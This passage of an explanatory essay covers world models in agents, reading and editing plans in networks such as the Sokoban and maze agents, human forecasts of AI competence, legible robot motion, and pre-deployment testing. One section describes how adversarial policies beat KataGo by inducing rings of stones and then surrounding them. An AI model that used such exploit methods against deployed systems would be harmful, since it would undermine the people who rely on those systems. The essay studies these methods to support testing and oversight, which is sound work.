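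P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is its failure rate.

An observer can recover the table without examining the agent's internal state, by offering the agent a choice between two goals and recording which one it pursues. Suppose a robot has to try a sticky door ten times, and each try has a 70 percent chance of opening it. If the robot first presses a green button, it succeeds when the door opens at most r times. If it first presses a red button, it succeeds when the door opens more than r times. With r set to 6, an ideal robot presses red, because the chance of more than six openings is 65 percent. With r set to 7, it presses green, because the chance of at most seven is 62 percent. The observer can infer from this switch that the door opens about seven times in ten.

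A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, so its choices only narrow the probability to a range. If P̂ is the observer's estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an outcome with a probability of one half, an estimate from a faultless agent at depth 51 is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the true probability. The same guarantee holds for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 501. Even a very unreliable agent must therefore have an accurate model if its failure rate stays within that limit on long enough chains. The guarantee is weak for rare outcomes, because the possible error can be larger than the probability.

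Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent must meet every goal right after its first action, it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even rough probabilities from such an agent's choices. An agent can therefore choose each turn well without having a model that would let it plan a longer route.

A simpler version of the method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The average error in the recovered table still fell as the agents learned to handle longer chains, at about the rate the theorem would suggest. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

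*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit makes sense in the door example, where a robot that tossed a coin to pick a button would succeed half the time however often the door opened, which is at least half the success rate of the best possible robot. The paper also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, and reports a version of the theorem for environments that the agent can only partly observe.

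*Model-free* agents learn to act without a component designed to predict the effects of their actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even action policies can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. The theorem makes this idea precise for agents that meet its conditions. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes don't appear to meet them, since a single detour usually made a ride fail.

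The theorem does not establish how the agent represents this information. The observer supplies the list of states, so the agent could use quite different ones internally, or spread the information over many separate rules that happen to agree. Richens and colleagues also point out that they proved that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it.

The recovered table describes the real environment rather than the agent's own model of it. Recovering that model, including its mistakes, would require assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally according to it. But the patchwork view disputes that a system acts consistently on a single model.

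### A goal that researchers could move

Forecasting an agent's route requires knowing where it is heading as well as what information it has about the environment. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find an agent's destination in its internal state. The agent, a neural network, had learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

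The network's activations at one stage consisted of 128 *channels*, each a grid of numbers that roughly corresponded to the maze. The researchers identified by eye 11 channels that tracked the cheese, then replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the key junction changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

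Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value could also redirect the agent. The agent then often headed for the matching part of the maze, but was hard to steer far from its usual path to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

These channels hold the location of a possible goal, but not a full plan. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. An observer who read the channels perfectly would know where the cheese was but not whether the agent would go there. Three distances measured on the maze predicted that choice with 82 percent accuracy without access to the network, compared with 71 percent for always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese.

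### Arrows on a Sokoban board

Researchers have found something closer to a full plan in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a model-free agent called DRC. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 activations for every square of the eight-by-eight board, and these carry over from one move to the next.

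The researchers trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depended on what the agent did later in the game, so a good probe had to find information about the agent's future behaviour.

Probes on the activations did far better than probes on the board. A probe that used only the 32 activations at a square did almost as well as one that also used the neighbouring squares, so the network stored each part of the plan at the square it concerned. The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although an arrow was sometimes missing.

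The routes grew over successive passes through the network. Some extended forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In one example, the network began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, the plan read from the network became a better prediction of what the agent eventually did. A plan read too early may therefore change before the agent acts on it.

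To test whether the agent used these arrows, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, knowing that the agent normally took the short one. For a square at position (x, y), the edit was

g′(x, y) ← g(x, y) + w

where g stands for the activations at that square and w for the probe's direction for the desired answer. They added "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each kind and compared the results with edits of similar size in random directions:

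| What the edit changed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random directions | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any large disturbance along the short route makes the network less likely to take it. Their success also varied widely between sets of random directions. The gap is still large, and in the examples shown, the rest of the arrows changed to fit the edited part, which would be hard to explain if the edit had only forced one move. However, the researchers had to repeat the "never" edit at every step, so the network may otherwise have returned to the short route.

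### How the network extends and abandons a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a network of the same design builds its routes. They could read the arrows directly from single channels, without probes. In one channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represented future movements of the boxes or the agent. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 58 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 11 percent, while doing so to a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41 percent.

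Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead. The network can therefore store two plans for the same square. If one box will cross it going right and another will later cross it going down, the network keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the first is over.

The network starts a route by raising the activations near boxes and targets. Its connections then extend the route one square at a time by copying a high activation to the next square in the same direction. The connections that turn a route are weaker, so it tends to continue straight until something blocks it. All these connections encode where each move leads, so they are part of a model of the environment, although nobody designed them to be.

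Walls produce negative values. When a growing route runs into a wall, the negative value spreads back along the route and weakens it. A new branch can then grow from an earlier square where another direction was possible. To check this, the researchers changed the negative values at some walls to positive ones. The network then kept the blocked route and planned a path through the wall. In a wider test, the same change stopped the network from erasing part of a route in 85 percent of cases for the long-term channels and 49 percent for the short-term channels.

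If two routes from a box are equally good, the one with slightly higher activations suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this, both routes stayed active.

This mechanism can make the network take a route that a person wouldn't. The network usually finds the shortest route because short routes connect first. But when Taufeeque and colleagues set up two partly built routes that each needed two more squares, the network chose the 13-square route over the seven-square one. Someone who had watched it only in ordinary levels would naturally have assumed that it compared lengths.

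The channels also show why the network can fail on large boards. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. On one 40-by-40 level, its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and it couldn't solve the puzzle. When some connections were strengthened by a factor of 1.2, the plan stayed active longer and the network solved the level, though strengthening them further could make the activations chaotic. An observer reading the channels could have seen the route fade before the agent got stuck.

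Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, and editing the channels worked more often than making edits based on probes. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86 percent of the time, against 83 percent for box probes. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53 and 21 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

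Channels that hold only the next move scored highest, at 99.7 percent. They allow good control but give an observer almost no warning. The late activations that Grant and colleagues replaced in the robot policy π0.5 may be similar.

Researchers may be able to read a finished plan without being able to predict which plan will form. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can also change the route for no obvious reason.

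Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more training runs, but all of these used the same design, whose activations are laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in another type of Sokoban network, but they leave open whether generic agents learn to plan in generic environments. Taufeeque and colleagues also cite hints of shorter plans in other systems, with chess networks looking a few moves ahead and language models anticipating later words in poems. A language model's activations have no fixed position for each place, so a plan for a route through a building would probably be harder to find in them.

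### Reading the plan or simulating the agent

An observer could also run a copy of the agent in a simulator and see what it does, without looking for a plan. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tests both methods on four kinds of Sokoban agent. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned model, DRC seems to plan without one, and IMPALA shows no sign of planning.

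The researchers trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast each agent's next five actions. A forecast counted only if all five were correct. The predictor also forecast whether the agent would stand on a particular blue square within five steps. The colour was assigned at random and had no effect on the game. For comparison, another version of the predictor saw only the current board and the agent's current action.

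With 50,000 training examples, this basic version forecast MuZero's next five actions correctly 40 percent of the time. Adding the sequence of moves that MuZero explored most often in its search raised the figure to 87 percent. Thinker's plans helped about as much. MuZero searches again after every move and can switch to a different plan, so forecasts based on a perfect reading of its current plan would still sometimes be wrong.

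These plans were unusually easy to read because the moves in MuZero's search are ordinary Sokoban moves. The researchers had also trained the agents' models to predict the picture of the board, which standard MuZero doesn't do.

For DRC and IMPALA, the predictor received the networks' activations instead, which moderately improved its action forecasts for both agents. IMPALA isn't thought to plan, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the predictor was using a plan. The activations may just have been a more convenient description of the board. Bush and colleagues later found detailed plans in a DRC agent by looking at each square separately, so a predictor given those plans might have done considerably better.

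Activations from DRC and IMPALA did not improve the forecasts about the blue square. Chung and colleagues suspect that the networks ignored it because it had no effect on their reward. In a further test, including earlier layers of IMPALA's network helped slightly, probably because those layers contained information about the square that later layers dropped.

Simulation worked best when the simulator was good. The researchers trained one to predict the next board, then ran DRC and IMPALA in it for five steps. The resulting forecasts of both the actions and the blue square were better than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. Simulation worked even for IMPALA, which may have no plan.

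The researchers then ran three tests in which an accurate model was hard to learn. In the first, they used a much smaller model, which in one case showed a box passing through a wall. In the second, they replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, although the model could predict only one outcome for each action. In the third, they displayed the agent up to one step away from its true position.

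Forecasts of actions generally got worse in all these tests, but those based on explicit plans worsened less than those based on simulation. One reason is that a faulty simulator can put the agent in a position it has never encountered, where it behaves differently than usual. Another is that an error in MuZero's own model affects both its plan and its actions, while an error in an observer's separate simulator affects only the forecast. Neither method was consistently better for the blue square.

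However, the researchers didn't simulate MuZero or Thinker, because each would have had to plan again at every simulated step. They therefore never compared the two methods on an agent with an explicit plan, and some of the difference may come from the agents. They also trained only one agent of each kind for the tests with faulty models.

### Which differences can be translated

A plan stored in unfamiliar coordinates is harder to read, but it can still be read. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many of the Sokoban channels are shifted from the board by a square or two, and that the shift varies between channels. Someone who laid such a channel over the board without correcting it could see a box's route running through a wall, and might conclude that the network represented the layout incorrectly. The researchers tried every shift of up to two squares in each direction and kept the one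 that fitted best, after which the routes made sense. The network's representation was accurate, though it differed from a person's picture of the board. This correction was simple, but a more foreign code might take far longer to translate.

An agent can also have a readable plan based on a wrong layout. If an agent in the six-room building believes there is a door between B and E where there is only a wall, its plan for getting from B to E will be to move one step south. An observer who can read the plan and knows about the wall can foresee both the attempt and its failure. The agent's next moves are harder to foresee, because it hasn't yet made the plan it will follow after it hits the wall. Here, reading the plan would be more useful than asking what a well-informed agent would do.

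Coarsening can make a system's plan unreadable, depending on how the system stores it. If an agent treats B and E as the same room but stores its plan as moves, an observer can still read "east, then south" and use the agent's true position to work out where that leads. If it stores the plan as a list of rooms, the list won't show whether it is heading for B or E. The observer may be able to work that out from the real layout, but translating the agent's representation more carefully won't help. Similarly, if a network's representation leaves out the blue square's marking, an observer can't tell from that representation whether the network's route crosses the square.

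If a system uses a patchwork of rules to produce one move at a time and never represents the next few, it has no plan to read. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes may work like this. They represent the direction of the destination, so an observer can tell roughly where the taxi will go but not which turns it will take. Local rules can also produce a plan, as they do in the Sokoban network. Each of its rules extends or erases a route by one square, and together they produce a route that an observer can read in advance.

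If a system has no plan, the observer has to run its policy in a simulator, as Chung and colleagues did with IMPALA. This requires a good simulator, and they doubt that one is feasible in some real settings, such as self-driving, where it would have to predict the car's camera images.

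## How people forecast a machine's actions, and where a different map misleads them

Most people who share a building with a robot guess what it will do next from what they have seen it do, since they can't read its activations or run a copy of it in a simulator. This usually works with other people. A colleague who can find the kitchen from the front door can probably find it from the back door too, because both trips use the same knowledge of the building. Making the same guess about a robot assumes that it has similar knowledge.

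### What people infer from a few successes

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people extrapolate from one answer by a language model to another, which they call the *human generalization function*. In an online survey, people estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks.

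Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so in later rounds the researchers favored pairs that were more likely to change one. The changes were fairly predictable. The researchers trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

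The researchers then compared these predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models, none of them current. Let b be a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each example scores

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

where α is the weight on questions the model gets wrong. It corresponds to someone who uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50 percent and α = 99 means 99 percent. After rescaling to a maximum of 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50 percent threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99 percent (0.379). Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored 0.466 and 0.392.

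Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes matter a lot, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, but the reversal is very small. At the 99 percent threshold, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly people's average doubt that the model would answer those questions correctly. This implies that people would give GPT-4 about a 62 percent chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61 percent. The comparison also used only 500 sampled pairs of questions, and it used BERT's estimates in place of people's actual beliefs. It is probably safer to conclude that people were overconfident in all eight models on the questions each got wrong than that they were most overconfident in GPT-4.

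The study covers question answering rather than movement, but one of its examples involves tracking positions. Llama-2 worked out where a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second right.

The researchers also prove that a model can do worse in use than another model even if it can answer everything the other can, and more. This happens if its extra successes lead people to trust it with questions it can't answer. By the same logic, a robot that can find its way around most of a building may cause more trouble than one that can navigate only a single corridor, because people will send it to the rooms it can't reach.

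### Predictable and legible motion

Roboticists have a more formal account of what people expect from a moving machine. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two properties. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly.

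*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual formulas. If C(ξ) is the cost of a path ξ, such as its length, the most predictable path to a known goal is the cheapest one:

ξ* = argmin C(ξ)

Legibility depends on the probability that the observer gives to the true goal g* after seeing the path up to each time t:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(g* | ξ₀→ₜ) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

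The integrals run from the start of the movement to the end, and f(t) gives more weight to early moments. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the left-hand of two cups standing side by side. A straight reach is predictable, but for most of the way an observer can't tell which cup the arm is heading for. An arc that swings left is longer but shows the target earlier.

Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported the prediction that the two properties can conflict. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), people new to the robot read its intentions better when it exaggerated its motion by departing moderately from the expected path. When it departed too far, they found the motion confusing and became less confident about the goal.

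Both formulas assume that the observer and the robot agree about the layout and about what makes one path better than another. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) defines predictability in terms of someone who "knows the task and environment", but the definition doesn't specify whether the robot knows the environment too. Researchers have relaxed the assumptions about the human. *SLOT-V* (2022) proposes learning what observers expect instead of writing a cost function by hand, and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a framework that allows for people who see the robot's actions imperfectly. These changes help a robot act in ways that suit its observers, but they don't help observers predict a robot whose map of the building is wrong.

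### A door that isn't there

A small grid shows what can go wrong. Squares 1 to 5 run west to east, and squares 6 to 10 lie directly south of them, with 6 below 1. A robot can move freely along each row. A wall separates the rows, and its only door is at the east end, between 5 and 10. The robot's map is correct except for a second door, between 3 and 8, that doesn't exist. The robot takes the shortest route on its map and, if two are equally short, the one with fewer turns.

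Every day the robot carries parcels from 1 to 10. The real route takes five moves, four east and one south. The route through the false door would also take five moves but has an extra turn, so the robot never tries it. It can make this delivery a thousand times without a mistake.

Then someone sends the robot from 1 to 9 instead. An observer who knows the building expects six moves, but the robot's map has a four-move route.

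| Move | What the observer expects | What the robot's map says to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | East to 2 | East to 2 |
| 2 | East to 3 | East to 3 |
| 3 | East to 4 | South to 8 |
| 4 | East to 5 | East to 9 |
| 5 | South to 10 | – |
| 6 | West to 9 | – |

The robot's behaviour fits both maps until the third move, when it turns into the wall. Its entire record of deliveries also fits both.

The false door can also mislead an observer about the robot's goal. Suppose the robot is in square 4 and could be going either to square 8 or to a charger in square 1. The observer thinks the two are equally likely at first. A simple version of the observer's reasoning divides a goal's probability by e (about 2.7) for each move the robot would have wasted if that were its goal:

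P(goal | moves so far) ∝ P(goal) · e^(−wasted moves)

The robot is actually going to 8, and the route on its map runs west to 3 and then south. When it moves west, the observer calculates that this wastes no moves if the robot is going to the charger. If it is going to 8, the move wastes two, because the real route, to the east, was four moves long, and the robot has now used one move and is still five away. The observer therefore becomes 88 percent sure that the robot is going to the charger. Someone who knew about the false door would still think the two goals equally likely.

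In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied the version of this problem in which people have the wrong model of the world. Standard methods for inferring goals assume that the actor knows how the world works and sometimes makes random mistakes. In simulations, these methods inferred the wrong goals when the actor's model was systematically wrong. Reddy and colleagues instead first estimated the actor's model from tasks with known goals, then used it to interpret new behaviour.

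They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with awkward thrusters. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. According to the method's estimate, their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. When software used that estimate to turn each player's input into the effect they seemed to intend, the players landed successfully more often.

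One task was not enough to identify a wrong model, because many different models can explain the same behaviour. Several tasks narrowed them down. The same applies to the grid. If the robot turns south at square 3 on its way to 9, it may have a false door on its map or the wrong destination. Two more runs, from 2 to 7 and from 6 to 4, would help distinguish these. The false door shortens the first route from seven moves to three and the second from six to four. If the robot tries to cross between 3 and 8 on both runs, once in each direction, a false door is by far the simplest explanation.

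In principle, an observer could infer the goal and the map together:

P(goal, map | moves) ∝ P(goal) · P(map) · P(moves | goal, map)

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula of this kind for goals and beliefs, but simplifies it by assuming that the agent knows its environment perfectly. Allowing for every possible map would be much harder. In continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues recovered models with at most seven adjustable numbers. They assumed that people acted almost optimally given those models, which a robot with a patchwork of rules may not do.

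### Go programs that misjudge rings

Go offers a real example of a spatial error hidden by a long record of success. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The strongest programs have been far better than any human for years. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. KataGo was set to play well above human level in those games.

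The opponent is weak enough at Go that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. An expert player on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

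Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings before. But in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, recalled that the problem first came to light in about 2020 or 2021, and that other Go programs he tested had it too. So somebody found it by setting up particular positions, while ordinary games had given users little reason to suspect it.

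KataGo learned by playing against itself, which may help explain why the error persisted. A player who misjudges a ring loses nothing if the opponent misjudges it too. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) measured this effect in Connect Four and Chomp, where a perfect solver can check every position. Programs trained through self-play sometimes won from positions the solver rated as lost, because their opponents failed to take advantage.

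Further training has not removed the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of KataGo that had practised on positions with rings, a version trained through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new program built on a different type of network. Each resisted particular attacks or played normal games well, but newly trained opponents still beat all of them using rings. The May 2024 version of KataGo lost 56 percent of its games to one such opponent.

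People see the rings in these attacks as variations on one shape, all about equally easy to defend against. The programs apparently didn't carry over what they learned from one variation to the next. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that only one contained a complete ring, and a few channels deep in KataGo's network responded very differently to the two. The network evidently detects something about the ring and may simply use that information wrongly. Tseng and colleagues may therefore go too far when they say that the programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs learn easily.

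Either way, KataGo is wrong about the board and not just representing it in an unfamiliar way, because the ring is about to be captured. Someone who judged KataGo by its record would expect it to save the ring like any competent player.

### Testing before deployment

The thousand deliveries in the grid example amount to one test repeated a thousand times. The grid has 90 combinations of start and destination. In 30 of them, the false door offers a shorter route, so the robot is certain to try it. Ten runs between randomly chosen squares would miss the error less than 2 percent of the time. Larger buildings need more random runs. If only one route in a hundred uses a false door, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of finding the error.

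A deliberate search for weak spots can be more efficient. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an automatic search for the weak spots of TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. The researchers had no perfect player for comparison, so they used a collection of weaker ones and found many situations in which at least one of them did better than TiZero. A tester could do something similar for a robot by running a plain route-finding program on the real floor plan and looking for trips on which the program does better than the robot.

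The layouts in such tests should differ in ways that affect the robot's route. A tester learns more about the robot's map by moving a doorway, a shelf or the target than by repainting the walls. Robot arms that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in their usual scenes still reached for an object's old position after researchers moved it.

How a machine moves through a space can also depend on how it expects others to move. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes an agent in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, that assumed it and its partner would always move around each other clockwise. A partner with a different habit could leave both stuck. This problem would never have appeared with training partners that shared the convention, so a robot's testers should include people who haven't learned to keep out of its way.

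Forcing a robot to take a detour can reveal errors that its preferred routes avoid. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes gave nearly perfect directions through Manhattan until researchers made them take a wrong turn. In the grid, a tester could block the way from 4 to 5 during the usual delivery. This would leave no real route to 10, so the robot should stop and report that. But because its map shows a false door, it will try to go through the wall at 3.

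Testers should also write down the route they expect before each run and investigate the first unexplained departure from it, even if the robot arrives, because it may have recovered from a mistake that would matter more elsewhere. If the robot can report the length of its planned route, testers can catch the error in the run from 1 to 9 before it moves, because it will report four moves when the building requires six. If they can read the plan from its activations, they would see the error in more detail. Some departures are harmless. A robot designed to make its goal clear to onlookers will sometimes take a longer path on purpose, so testers need to know what it was designed to do.

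Relying on a robot to signal its uncertainty is risky. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends that robots move more predictably as uncertainty grows, and that they give way or ask when their motion can't make the situation clear. This is good advice for a robot that can't see well or can't tell what someone wants. But a robot whose map shows a door that isn't there has no basis for treating it as uncertain, just as KataGo rated its wins as almost certain in games it was about to lose.

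### Working with animals and tools

People work well with animals and tools that represent space differently from them. A rider doesn't know how a horse represents a field, and few owners of a robot lawnmower could say how it decides where to turn. It would be strange to require people to understand a machine's model of space before they work with it.

Different blind spots can even be useful. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) notes that some peculiar chess problems defeat very strong programs but can be solved by human reasoning. It reproduces in simplified form the old finding that a human and a machine can play better chess together than either does alone, and suggests that such teams need some guide to how far to trust each member. KataGo's users also got years of good analysis from the program even though it misjudged rings. They could ignore its advice, and a bad evaluation could lose them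 a game at most.

In these cases people usually have long experience of the animal or tool in many situations, or a way to limit the damage it can do. The rider has seen the horse meet dogs, gates and puddles. The lawnmower has a boundary it can't cross and a blade that stops when someone lifts the machine. A robot in a new building has no comparable track record there, and a software update can change its behaviour overnight.

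Physical limits are still the best first precaution because they work whatever is on the robot's map. With a low top speed and a sensor that stops it on contact, the robot in the grid would bump gently into the wall at square 3 and do no harm. These limits are less help to someone standing in square 3 with a ladder when the robot sets off from 4 to 8. That person knows where the only door is and expects the robot to go east, but it comes west towards the ladder.
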